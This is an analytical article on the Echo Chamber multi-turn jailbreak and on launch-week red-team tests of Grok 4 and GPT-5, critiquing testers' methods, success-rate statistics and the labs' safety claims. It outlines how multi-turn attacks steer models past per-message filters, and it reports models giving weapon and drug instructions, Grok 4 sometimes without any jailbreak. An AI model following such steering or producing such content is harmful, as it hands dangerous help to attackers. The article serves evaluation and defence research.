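# NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber jailbreak and the launch-week tests of Grok 4 and GPT-5

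## What was tested, by whom and when

Echo Chamber is a technique for getting AI chatbots to produce content that their developers trained them to refuse. NeuralTrust, a security company with offices in Barcelona and London, disclosed it on 23 June 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released its new flagship model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its own, GPT-5, on 7 August. NeuralTrust reported within two days of each release that it had broken the new model's safeguards. A second security company, SPLX, ran more than a thousand attack scenarios against each model and published poor results for both. A third security company, Tenable, said it had also broken GPT-5's safeguards within a day of its release.

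### Terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. That content can be trivial or dangerous, so readers can't tell from a headline about a jailbreak what the model produced. In a 2024 post on jailbreaks, Microsoft gave a chatbot that talks like a pirate as a mild example and detailed instructions for illegal activities as a serious one. Published definitions differ on whether mild cases count. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak by its aim of getting around restrictions on a model's output, whatever those restrictions are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word only for prompts meant to elicit harmful content.

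A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer or company gives a model before the user's first message. For example, a museum running a treasure hunt for children might put a chatbot on its website and instruct it to answer questions about the collection, offer hints and never reveal where the treasure is. The system prompt is only one of several safeguards. Training also teaches a model to refuse some requests without needing a system prompt, and many services add separate filters that screen the model's input and output.

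A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages of a conversation. For example, a child might get the chatbot to reveal the hiding place by asking several questions about the museum's rooms, without ever asking for the hiding place itself. Getting it with one cleverly worded message would be a single-turn jailbreak.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. NIST's glossary describes it as "structured", and the glossary in the *International AI Safety Report* describes it as "systematic". The launch-week tests of 2025 ranged from large automated runs to a single conversation.

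If the staff hold twenty conversations and the chatbot reveals the hiding place in five, the attack success rate is 25%. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of working and no attempt affects another. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers arrive at these rates, gives the example of *p* = 1%. The attacker then succeeds about 1% of the time with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400, although the model is equally resistant in each case.

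A person or program also has to judge which answers count as successes, and the same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks a harmless answer as a success with probability *f*, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*. If the judge makes this mistake one time in twenty, it would report at least one success in twenty attempts 64% of the time, even if every answer was harmless.

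A system card (or model card) is a lab's report on a model's safety tests and their results. For the museum's chatbot, the card might record how often the underlying model revealed secrets of this sort in testing, and under what conditions. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5, but xAI released Grok 4 without one (Fortune, 2025).

### The attack and the problem it poses for defenders

Echo Chamber is a multi-turn attack that spreads the attacker's aim over a conversation so that no single message looks objectionable. This is a problem for any defence that checks messages one at a time. A filter on the museum's chatbot might block every message that asks for the hiding place but still allow each innocent question about the rooms. The pattern of questions reveals what the child is trying to find out, but such a filter never examines that pattern.

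Microsoft researchers had encountered this problem more than a year earlier. In April 2024 they described Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that gradually leads a model towards forbidden content. By Microsoft's account, its standard filter could not detect the attack because no individual message was a threat and keywords alone were not enough. The company then had the filter examine the whole preceding conversation, which significantly reduced the attack's effectiveness even with the old detectors unchanged. Microsoft published no figure for the reduction. It also described a second defence, a separate AI system that monitors the conversation from outside to detect attacks, so that malicious instructions to the chatbot do not influence it.

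NeuralTrust (2025) called Echo Chamber "a new class of threat", which is too strong. The specific technique may be new, but Microsoft had already published a multi-turn jailbreak that exploited the same weakness. NeuralTrust also advised defenders to monitor whole conversations. This advice favours what NeuralTrust sells, but Microsoft had reached the same conclusion from its own products.

Microsoft also said that Crescendo defeated the controls on what the model would write but did not endanger other users' privacy or the security of the AI system itself. Likewise, the jailbreaks of Grok 4 and GPT-5 reported in summer 2025 did not in themselves give anyone access to xAI's or OpenAI's computers.

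### The sequence of tests

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June | NeuralTrust discloses Echo Chamber |
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 11 July | NeuralTrust reports a jailbreak of Grok 4 |
| 14 July | SPLX reports its tests of Grok 4 |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 8 August | NeuralTrust and SPLX each report on GPT-5 |
| 11 August | Tenable describes a GPT-5 jailbreak that it dates to within 24 hours of release |

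NeuralTrust picked a forbidden result and tried to reach it through conversation. Its testers worked in a black-box setting, with no access to the model's internals, like an outside user. The June disclosure covered models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5. For Grok 4, the main target was instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. Echo Chamber moved the model in that direction but did not produce the instructions by itself, according to the company's account in SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* (2025), and NeuralTrust succeeded only after adding Crescendo. It then tried the combination on other forbidden subjects, including illegal drugs and toxic substances, with success rates that varied by subject.

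NeuralTrust described a different attack in each of its three reports. It used Echo Chamber alone in the June report, combined it with Crescendo in the July report on Grok 4, and combined it with storytelling in the August report on GPT-5. Because the attack changed along with the model, the reports cannot show whether GPT-5 resisted better or worse than Grok 4, or whether either resisted better than the models in the June report.

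SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that NeuralTrust concentrated on one targeted technique, whereas SPLX (also known as SplxAI) sent more than 1,000 hostile prompts covering many kinds of failure. SPLX's "security" category covered jailbreaks, attempts to reach sensitive data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text that competes with the application developer's instructions. "Safety" covered harmful content and potential misuse. "Business alignment" covered requirements such as refusing off-topic tasks and not promoting a competitor. SPLX's overall scores therefore measure a good deal besides jailbreaking, including business failures that few people would call safety failures.

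SPLX mainly varied the system prompt. *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (SplxAI, 2025) described three levels. At the first, the model had no system prompt. At the second, it had a short one of the kind an ordinary software company might write, here for a finance chatbot. At the third, SPLX's Prompt Hardening tool had rewritten the instructions, testing and revising them until the model resisted the original attacks. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) used the same three levels, and each report compared the new model with GPT-4o.

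Testing the bare model is legitimate because it shows how much protection training alone provides, but most people don't use the model in this form. SPLX's own examples of where people would encounter it were hobbyists' scripts and misconfigured developer accounts. The harshest findings on both models came from this level. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* (2025) pointed out that even light instructions made a large difference in the Grok 4 tests. What it means to say that Grok 4 or GPT-5 failed SPLX's tests therefore depends on which level the figure belongs to.

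Tenable (2025) presented the narrowest evidence, which was screenshots of one conversation in which the testers used a version of Crescendo to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail from GPT-5 in four questions. Tenable did not report a success rate or how many conversations it had tried. Its post adds a second team that used a different technique to get the same kind of content from the same model in the same week.

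### The testers and their interests

NeuralTrust and SPLX both sell defences against the failures they reported. NeuralTrust's products in 2025 included TrustGate, a gateway between a company and the AI models it uses, and TrustTest, a red-teaming tool. In its announcement of Echo Chamber, dated 26 June, three days after the disclosure, NeuralTrust said it had already built the attack into both products so that customers could simulate and block it. When the company raised $20 million from investors in June 2026, NeuralTrust (2026) cited Echo Chamber as an example of how its research continued "to define the field".

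SPLX sold a similar range of products. Kovacs (2025), in *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX*, lists automated red-teaming, prompt hardening and runtime guardrails among them, and reports that the company was founded in 2023 and raised $9 million in total. The cloud security company Zscaler bought it in November 2025, three months after the GPT-5 report. SPLX ended that report with an invitation to book a free scan, and in its Grok 4 report it credited its own tool with making the model ready for business use. Tenable also ended its post by recommending one of its own products.

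This kind of interest can distort the evidence even if nobody makes anything up. A company that fails to break a new model has little to announce, so failed attacks are less likely to be made public than successful ones. The testers also choose the forbidden subjects, the number of attempts, the system prompt and the standard for success, and each choice can change the result. They also have a reason to work quickly, because press attention is highest in launch week. SPLX's Grok 4 report appeared on the day xAI announced that the model would be available to the US government, and about a week after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X.

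Press coverage did little to correct for this. SecurityWeek relayed NeuralTrust's account of the Grok 4 test without running its own, so its article isn't further evidence of the result. SecureWorld called the two GPT-5 reports "independent", which is fair in the sense that neither company worked for OpenAI, but the four outside commentators it quoted were all executives at other security companies.

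The reports are still useful despite the testers' commercial interest, because a tester's motive does not change whether a model wrote a set of instructions. One genuine transcript is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and other testers can try for a similar result, as Tenable did with GPT-5. Commercial interest is a bigger problem for claims about how often a safeguard fails or which of two models is safer, because those depend on all the tester's choices. Readers need to know the number of attempts, the conditions and the method of judging before giving such claims much weight.

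The labs have the opposite interest, because they sell the models and gain when their own tests look reassuring. Excluding every tester with a commercial stake would leave almost nobody to test a new model in its first week. Both security companies also published details that did not help them. NeuralTrust acknowledged that Echo Chamber alone had not been enough against Grok 4, and SPLX published results in which GPT-5 scored slightly lower overall with SPLX's own hardened prompt than with a basic one.

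## Checking the reported results

Readers can check a jailbreak report by finding out which model and setup the testers used, how many attempts they made, what they counted as success, and whether their scores are consistent across tests. NeuralTrust's launch-week reports are weakest on the number of attempts. SPLX ran many more tests, but its scores changed between July and August in ways it did not explain.

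### Which model and setup the testers used

NeuralTrust published three reports in summer 2025 and reported two more experiments in January 2026 in a research paper, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*. Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues wrote the paper, and all of them were NeuralTrust staff except one academic.

| Published | Target | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Five OpenAI and Google models | 200 per model, by the company's count | Over 90% success in four content categories, over 40% in the two weakest |
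| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Not given | 67%, 50% and 30% on three topics |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-chat | Not given | One success on one topic |
| January 2026, by hand | Five models, including Grok 4 | Up to four per task | Success in 14 of 15 pairings of model and task |
| January 2026, automated | Seven models, including GPT-5 mini and nano | About one per model and task | 45.0% overall |

The highest rates come from the oldest models. NeuralTrust's *Echo Chamber* (2025), the June disclosure, lists GPT-4o and four smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI and Google. Elsewhere it mentions only "two leading LLMs", so it is unclear how many models the rates cover.

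*Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) describes manual tests of Grok 4 through the API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt, so NeuralTrust's rates are for the bare model. Pignati also compares Grok 4's 30–67% with 10% for GPT-4o, which he labels "hardened". Because only GPT-4o was protected, this comparison cannot show which model is safer.

The name GPT-5 covers several models. OpenAI reported separate safety results for a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. NeuralTrust said it attacked gpt-5-chat. SPLX noted that GPT-5 switches automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model, but did not say which one it had attacked.

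It is also unclear what SPLX's basic system prompt was. In July it was a short prompt for a finance chatbot. In August SPLX described it as a generic layer of safety instructions, and elsewhere in the same report attributed it to OpenAI. If the two prompts differed, the Grok 4 and GPT-5 scores with the basic prompt are not comparable.

### How many attempts they made

NeuralTrust reported success rates against Grok 4 of 67% for Molotov cocktail instructions, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for toxins, but did not publish the number of attempts. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* repeated the percentages without that number. Pignati's page, which NeuralTrust last updated in October 2026, still does not include it.

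A rate of 67% could mean 2 successes in 3 attempts or 67 in 100. A 95% confidence interval makes the difference visible. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For small yes-or-no tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed rate in *n* attempts and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

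(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 21–94% |
| 20 of 30 | 67% | 49–81% |
| 67 of 100 | 67% | 57–75% |

The more familiar textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 13–120% for 2 of 3, and no success rate can exceed 100%.

The three Grok 4 percentages give some indication of the minimum number of attempts. If NeuralTrust rounded to whole numbers, 30% requires at least 10 attempts, but 67% requires only 3 and 50% only 2. If all three topics had the same number of attempts, each would have had at least 30. The published accounts give no evidence that the numbers were equal, so the ranking of the topics could be due to chance. For example, with 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval for toxins would be 11–60%, which overlaps heavily with the 21–94% for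 2 successes in 3.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Grok 4's safeguards stopped the first trial and that the testers then adjusted their approach. NeuralTrust did not say whether its success rates include such early failures. Leaving them out would make the rates higher.

The evidence for GPT-5 is more limited. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, reports a "successful instance" on one topic, the Molotov cocktail, and calls the results qualitative. The number of attempts is unknown, so the success rate could be 1% or 100%.

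In June NeuralTrust reported 200 attempts per model, but the breakdown it gave, 10 attempts with each of two versions of the attack in eight content categories, totals 160. That is only 20 attempts per category on each model. If 19 of those 20 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 76–99%. Even that range is too narrow, because the formula assumes independent attempts, and ten repeats of one version provide less information than ten different versions would.

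The January 2026 paper is much better documented, and its code, data and transcripts are public. In manual tests, the researchers tried three tasks on each of five models: a racist manifesto, an article claiming that all vaccines are unsafe, and Molotov cocktail instructions. Every attempt succeeded except the Molotov cocktail instructions on GPT-4.1. These tests used public chat services with their own safeguards, so the three successes against Grok 4 are better evidence about the product people use than the July rates are.

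However, each task allowed up to four attempts, and most attempts included retries after a refusal. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Extra attempts may also explain why the paper lists the Molotov task as a success for Echo Chamber, when in the July report Echo Chamber needed help from Crescendo to get the instructions from Grok 4.

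*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition alone can raise a success rate. The Microsoft researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's answers set high, and counted the request as a success if any answer complied. By that measure, 83% of the requests succeeded. An earlier study that asked the same model once per request reported 31%, though it used a different judge.

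The automated experiment in the January paper avoids this problem by running each attack about once per model and task. Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of runs, Crescendo in 28.6%, and DAN, an old single-message jailbreak, in 9.5%. With seven models and 12 tasks, there should be 84 runs per attack. Echo Chamber's rate fits 36 successes in 80 runs, and the paper does not explain why four are missing. Counting those as failures would lower the rate only to 42.9%, still well above Crescendo's 28.6% (24 of 84). The Wilson intervals are 35–56% for Echo Chamber and 20–39% for Crescendo, which is moderate evidence that Echo Chamber did better on these tasks.

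That advantage comes entirely from the older models, as the counts implied by the paper's percentages show:

| Target | Echo Chamber | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4.1 and Gemini models | 32 of 57 (56%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 4 of 23 (17%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

This experiment used the same attacks on older and newer models, which the launch-week reports did not do. The two small GPT-5 models were considerably harder to break with Echo Chamber. The experiment did not include the full GPT-5 or Grok 4.

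### What they counted as success

In June NeuralTrust counted as a success any "harmful, restricted, or policy-violating content" that came without a refusal or safety warning, so a swear word and advice on self-harm each count as one success. The success rates exceeded 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, and were about 80% for misinformation and self-harm. The lowest rates, just over 40%, were for profanity and illegal activity. Illegal activity is the category closest to the later Molotov tests.

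NeuralTrust nevertheless claimed in its press release that the rate was above 90% for categories including "illegal instructions". SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease* and SC Media's *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context* both reported the lower figure. NeuralTrust also acknowledged "occasional false positives" among the June successes because some answers were ambiguous or incomplete, but it did not say how many there were.

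The standard for success was stricter for Grok 4 than in the January paper's automated experiment. According to Pignati, Grok 4 had to produce step-by-step harmful output that matched the objective. In the automated experiment, an answer to the Molotov task counted as a success if it contained the ingredients or the instructions. Neither standard requires the instructions to be correct, so a success does not show that the answer would help anyone do harm.

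Alobaid and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both to generate the automated attacks and to judge the answers, and it was also one of the seven targets. They added a second judging step and reviewed the best-performing attacks by hand, but did not publish the judge's error rate. This matters even for comparisons that use the same judge throughout. If a model's true success rate is *α*, the rate that testers can expect to report is:

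(share of real successes the judge recognises) × *α* + (share of failures it wrongly marks as successes) × (1 − *α*)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of the attacks on each correctly. The reported success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The rate would be 60%, for instance, if the judge counted 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes.

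SPLX's scores, by contrast, measure resistance to attack on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. According to *Model Benchmarks*, a page of SplxAI's product documentation, failures in tests with a higher risk priority lower the score more, but the page does not list the weights. A security score of 90 therefore does not mean that the model resisted 90% of attacks. CyberScoop blurred the distinction between scores and pass rates when it wrote that Grok 4's "success rates" had jumped to 90% with light prompting.

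### Whether SPLX's scores are stable

SPLX published no overall score for Grok 4, so the table gives that model's security and safety scores.

| Model and score | No system prompt | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, security (July) | 0.30 | 90.74 | 93.60 |
| Grok 4, safety (July) | 0.42 | 98.81 | 100 |
| GPT-5, overall (August) | 11 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o, overall (August) | 29 | 81 | 97 |

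Taken at face value, these scores mean that a short system prompt fixed most of Grok 4's problems and that GPT-5 was less safe than the older GPT-4o at every level. One way to check them is to compare SPLX's July and August results for GPT-4o, which it tested without a system prompt both times. GPT-4o's safety score rose from 18.04 to 20.06, while its security score rose from 33.78 to 81.95.

That 48-point change, which SPLX did not mention, is larger than the July security gap between GPT-4o and Grok 4. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o, or SPLX may have changed its attacks or scoring. Until someone explains the change, comparing Grok 4's July scores with GPT-5's August scores is unreliable. The comparison would make Grok 4 look far safer with a basic prompt, where GPT-5 scored only 43.27 for security and 57.15 for safety.

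In the August tests, adding the basic prompt lowered GPT-4o's security score from 81.95 to 52.37 but raised GPT-5's from 2.26 to 43.27. Some of the security tests check whether a model leaks confidential context, and a model without a system prompt has less to leak. This might explain why GPT-4o's score fell, but it makes GPT-5's near-zero score without a prompt harder to understand.

GPT-5's slightly lower overall score with the hardened prompt is also hard to square with its category scores:

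| GPT-5 score | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 43.27 | 55.40 |
| Safety | 57.15 | 51.57 |
| Hallucination and trustworthiness | 100 | 100 |
| Business alignment | 43.06 | 67.32 |
| Plain average of the four | 60.9 | 68.6 |
| SPLX's overall score | 57 | 55 |

The unweighted average of the category scores rises by almost eight points, while SPLX's overall score drops by two. SplxAI's *Overview Page* describes the overall score as a combination of the category scores but gives no formula. Safety was the only category that fell. If the overall score is a weighted average with the same weights at both levels, safety's weight must be about 70% or more. Someone who cares mainly about security or business alignment could reasonably conclude from the same data that the hardened prompt helped.

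GPT-5's safety score fell after SPLX's hardening, although SPLX wrote that the hardening brought the model to "enterprise-grade safety levels". The Overview Page classes any overall score from 30 to 59.9 as high risk.

The business alignment scores mean little without a system prompt, because a chatbot that hasn't been told it works for a museum has no basis for treating a question about recipes as off-topic. At the first level, SPLX gave Grok 4 and GPT-4o a score of 0.00 in this category and GPT-5 a score of 1.74. These low scores are a poor reason to call any model unsafe. GPT-5 would still do badly if the category were left out, since its security and safety scores were also very low without a prompt.

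The scores with the hardened prompt have the opposite bias. SPLX tuned that prompt against its original attacks and did not say whether it used new ones for the final scores. If it reused the originals, Grok 4's 93.60 and 100 show how well the prompt stops the attacks it was designed for, and new attacks could succeed more often.

### Grok 4 without a jailbreak

*xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post by an independent first-time poster on the discussion site LessWrong, reached an even harsher conclusion about Grok 4 than either company. The poster tested the model on 10 and 11 July, avoiding jailbreak techniques and mostly just asking. Grok 4 gave detailed answers on subjects including chemical weapons, illegal drugs and suicide methods, sometimes after its visible reasoning had labelled the request dangerous or illegal. In an update on 15 July, the poster wrote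 that xAI appeared to have added simple keyword filters on some topics, but that these did not stop the requests described in the post.

The post's author did not report the number of attempts or a success rate, and responsibly redacted parts of the answers, which makes them harder to check. Still, the post did not advertise a product, and it supports SPLX's finding that Grok 4's training alone provided little protection. It fits less well with the near-perfect safety score that SPLX reported with a basic prompt. The author mentioned a price of $30, which suggests they used the subscription version of Grok 4, to which xAI adds its own system prompt. If so, a system prompt did not reliably prevent harmful answers in ordinary use.

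The post also makes NeuralTrust's July result harder to interpret. Grok 4 must have refused some requests, since its safeguards stopped NeuralTrust's first trial. But NeuralTrust did not report how often the model complied when asked directly for the same content. Without that baseline, a 67% success rate does not show how much the jailbreak added. The January paper does report that baseline for its automated experiment, in which all seven models refused the direct requests, but Grok 4 was not one of them.

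## Comparing the results with what the labs had said at launch

Whether a successful jailbreak shows that a lab misdescribed its model depends on what the lab claimed, which model the claim covers and what test supports it. If a child gets a museum's chatbot to reveal a secret hiding place, that disproves a claim by the staff that nobody can get the secret out, but not a claim that the chatbot kept it in 95 of 100 test conversations. OpenAI's claims about GPT-5 were specific enough to check in this way, but xAI published no safety results for Grok 4 at launch.

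### Which GPT-5 model OpenAI's claims cover

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router in ChatGPT sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and OpenAI says this also helps it resist attempts to bypass safety rules.

Jordà wrote that NeuralTrust had attacked gpt-5-chat, a name that OpenAI did not use in its system card. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that developers could use ChatGPT's non-reasoning model as gpt-5-chat-latest, while gpt-5 meant the reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat*, the model's page for developers, also describes it as the GPT-5 model used in ChatGPT. NeuralTrust's target was therefore almost certainly the model called gpt-5-main in the system card.

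| Name in the system card | Name for developers | Earlier model it succeeds | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | gpt-5-chat-latest | GPT-4o | NeuralTrust, August 2025 |
| gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5 | o3 | Possibly SPLX, August 2025 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini and -nano | gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano | o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano | NeuralTrust, January 2026 |

It is less clear which model SPLX tested. The automatic switching that it mentioned is a feature of ChatGPT, whereas developers who request gpt-5 always get the reasoning model. SPLX ran tests without a system prompt, which suggests that it used the developer interface. It may therefore have tested gpt-5-thinking, though it could also have chosen gpt-5-chat.

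### What OpenAI claimed for safe-completions

OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models with safe-completions, a method that judges the model's answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused when the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

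The training has two main stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. Each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

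*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose detailed instructions for a weapon score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can without giving the dangerous details.

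In principle, this is a good defence against multi-turn attacks, because the attacker still needs a harmful answer even if each message looks innocent. Yuan and colleagues mention jailbreaks that start with a seemingly legitimate pretext and move towards operational detail, and they argue that their method discourages such detail. It failed to do so when NeuralTrust jailbroke gpt-5-chat.

However, OpenAI claimed only that safe-completions made its models more helpful, their remaining failures less severe, and their answers safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, gpt-5-thinking answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for dual-use requests and 10 points for malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to a set of biological prompts, 14.7% of gpt-5-thinking's were moderately or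 highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

In a separate test on illicit behaviour, with prompts taken from ordinary ChatGPT use, human reviewers rated 90% of gpt-5-thinking's answers safe or borderline safe, against 85% for o3. NeuralTrust's single unsafe answer is compatible with that result, since the reviewers considered about one answer in ten unsafe. To contradict OpenAI's claim, a tester would have to run the same attacks on GPT-5 and an older model and show that GPT-5 did no better.

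OpenAI's evidence has gaps too. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completions improved safety on dual-use requests but made little overall difference on malicious ones, and results were slightly worse for those about illicit activity. The paper has no results for gpt-5-main, the model NeuralTrust attacked.

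OpenAI and outside testers can also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Under OpenAI's policy, an answer about wrongdoing is unsafe if it would make harmful action materially easier, but a general overview can be acceptable. In its January experiment, NeuralTrust counted a jailbreak as successful if the model named the ingredients of a Molotov cocktail. OpenAI might have graded some of those answers as safe.

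### How GPT-5 did in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests

OpenAI tested GPT-5 with what its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) calls "an adaptation" of StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its existing tests for forbidden content, and an automated grader checked the answers against OpenAI's policy. The table gives the share of answers that the grader did not mark as unsafe.

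| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit (non-violent crime) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
| Violence | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Sexual content | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.961 |

OpenAI's gpt-5-main failed on 6.6% of illicit requests, about 13 times as often as gpt-5-thinking. It also scored slightly lower than GPT-4o in three of the four categories, and OpenAI described it only as "close to parity" with the older model.

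SPLX found GPT-5 less safe than GPT-4o, but whether this matches OpenAI's scores depends on which GPT-5 model SPLX tested. If it tested gpt-5-main, the results broadly agree, because most of OpenAI's scores also put that model behind GPT-4o, though by a much smaller margin. If it tested gpt-5-thinking, the results conflict, because OpenAI's scores put that model ahead of GPT-4o in every category. SPLX could largely settle the question by naming the model.

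NeuralTrust's result is easier to reconcile with the table. If each attempt on gpt-5-main had an independent 6.6% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 49% of the time. For gpt-5-thinking, with a 0.5% chance per attempt, the figure would be 5%. Real attempts are not independent, and Echo Chamber may work more or less often than the jailbreaks OpenAI used. Still, OpenAI's own numbers were no reason to expect gpt-5-main to withstand a persistent attacker.

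The main weakness of OpenAI's test is that it used known jailbreaks. A developer can train a model to resist published attacks without making it equally resistant to new ones. OpenAI also inserted the jailbreaks into prepared requests, whereas a multi-turn attacker can adapt to the model's replies. The card does not list the jailbreaks or give the number of requests.

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are closer in form to a multi-turn attack, because most of their conversations have several rounds of messages. The conversations are difficult ones modelled on real ChatGPT use. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main did significantly better than GPT-4o on violent and non-violent illicit requests, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

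OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, gives scores for ChatGPT's default model as it stood on 15 August, eight days after launch. The model avoided disallowed content in 78.2% of the tests on violent wrongdoing and 72.0% of those on non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI warned that these results do not represent ordinary use, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Still, the model often failed in hard conversations even without a specialised jailbreak.

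OpenAI also disclosed that gpt-5-main had regressed on tests of what it calls the instruction hierarchy, and promised a fix. It trains its models to prioritize the system prompt over the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions over the user's. One of the tests measures whether a user can extract a secret from the system prompt. If SPLX tested gpt-5-main, the regression might partly explain why SPLX's hardened prompt helped GPT-5 less than GPT-4o, but nobody has shown that it does.

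### What Microsoft and other red-teamers reported

Microsoft's red team spent several weeks attacking gpt-5-thinking, using more than 70 experts and automated tools that ran almost a million hostile conversations. According to OpenAI's system card, the team concluded that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model and strongly resisted generic single-turn jailbreaks. But it found that tailored multi-turn attacks "may occasionally succeed"; these take a lot of effort and generally cause only moderate harm.

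OpenAI acknowledged on launch day that attacks of the same general kind as Echo Chamber could work. A Molotov cocktail recipe could also plausibly count as moderate harm. The outside results might contradict Microsoft's statement about effort, since NeuralTrust reported its success within a day and Tenable needed only four questions.

The evidence is weak even on effort. NeuralTrust attacked gpt-5-main, which Microsoft's statement did not cover, and it is unknown how many times NeuralTrust and Tenable failed before they succeeded. Microsoft's claim is also hard to refute because the card gives no success rate, although a million conversations should have been enough to calculate one.

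The public announcements made broader claims than the system card. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of product for responsible AI, attributing the strong safety profile to "GPT-5" without limiting it to gpt-5-thinking. Microsoft had a commercial reason to present GPT-5 favourably, because it was adding the model to its Copilot products. OpenAI's announcement for developers also called GPT-5 "more robust". ChatGPT users could reasonably have assumed that these statements covered the model answering most of their questions, but OpenAI's jailbreak scores for that model showed no overall improvement on GPT-4o. The outside results are stronger evidence against the announcements than against the card.

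Other external red-teamers also focused on gpt-5-thinking. In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks. In blind comparisons, they judged gpt-5-thinking's answers safer than o3's 65.1% of the time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), a commentary on the card, objects that the win rate is weak evidence of how dangerous the answers were. A model can win most comparisons and still give an attacker useful help.

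OpenAI has also changed its figure for total external red-teaming. The card now gives more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 testers and experts. In August 2025 CyberScoop quoted the same sentence with "more than 9,000 hours", as did Mowshowitz, so a misquotation is unlikely. OpenAI gives no reason for the change next to the new figure, although it labels another section of the card as added in April 2026. The change lowers the average from roughly 22 hours per tester to roughly 12, but neither total measures how well the model resisted attacks.

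### Why a Molotov cocktail does not test the biological safeguards

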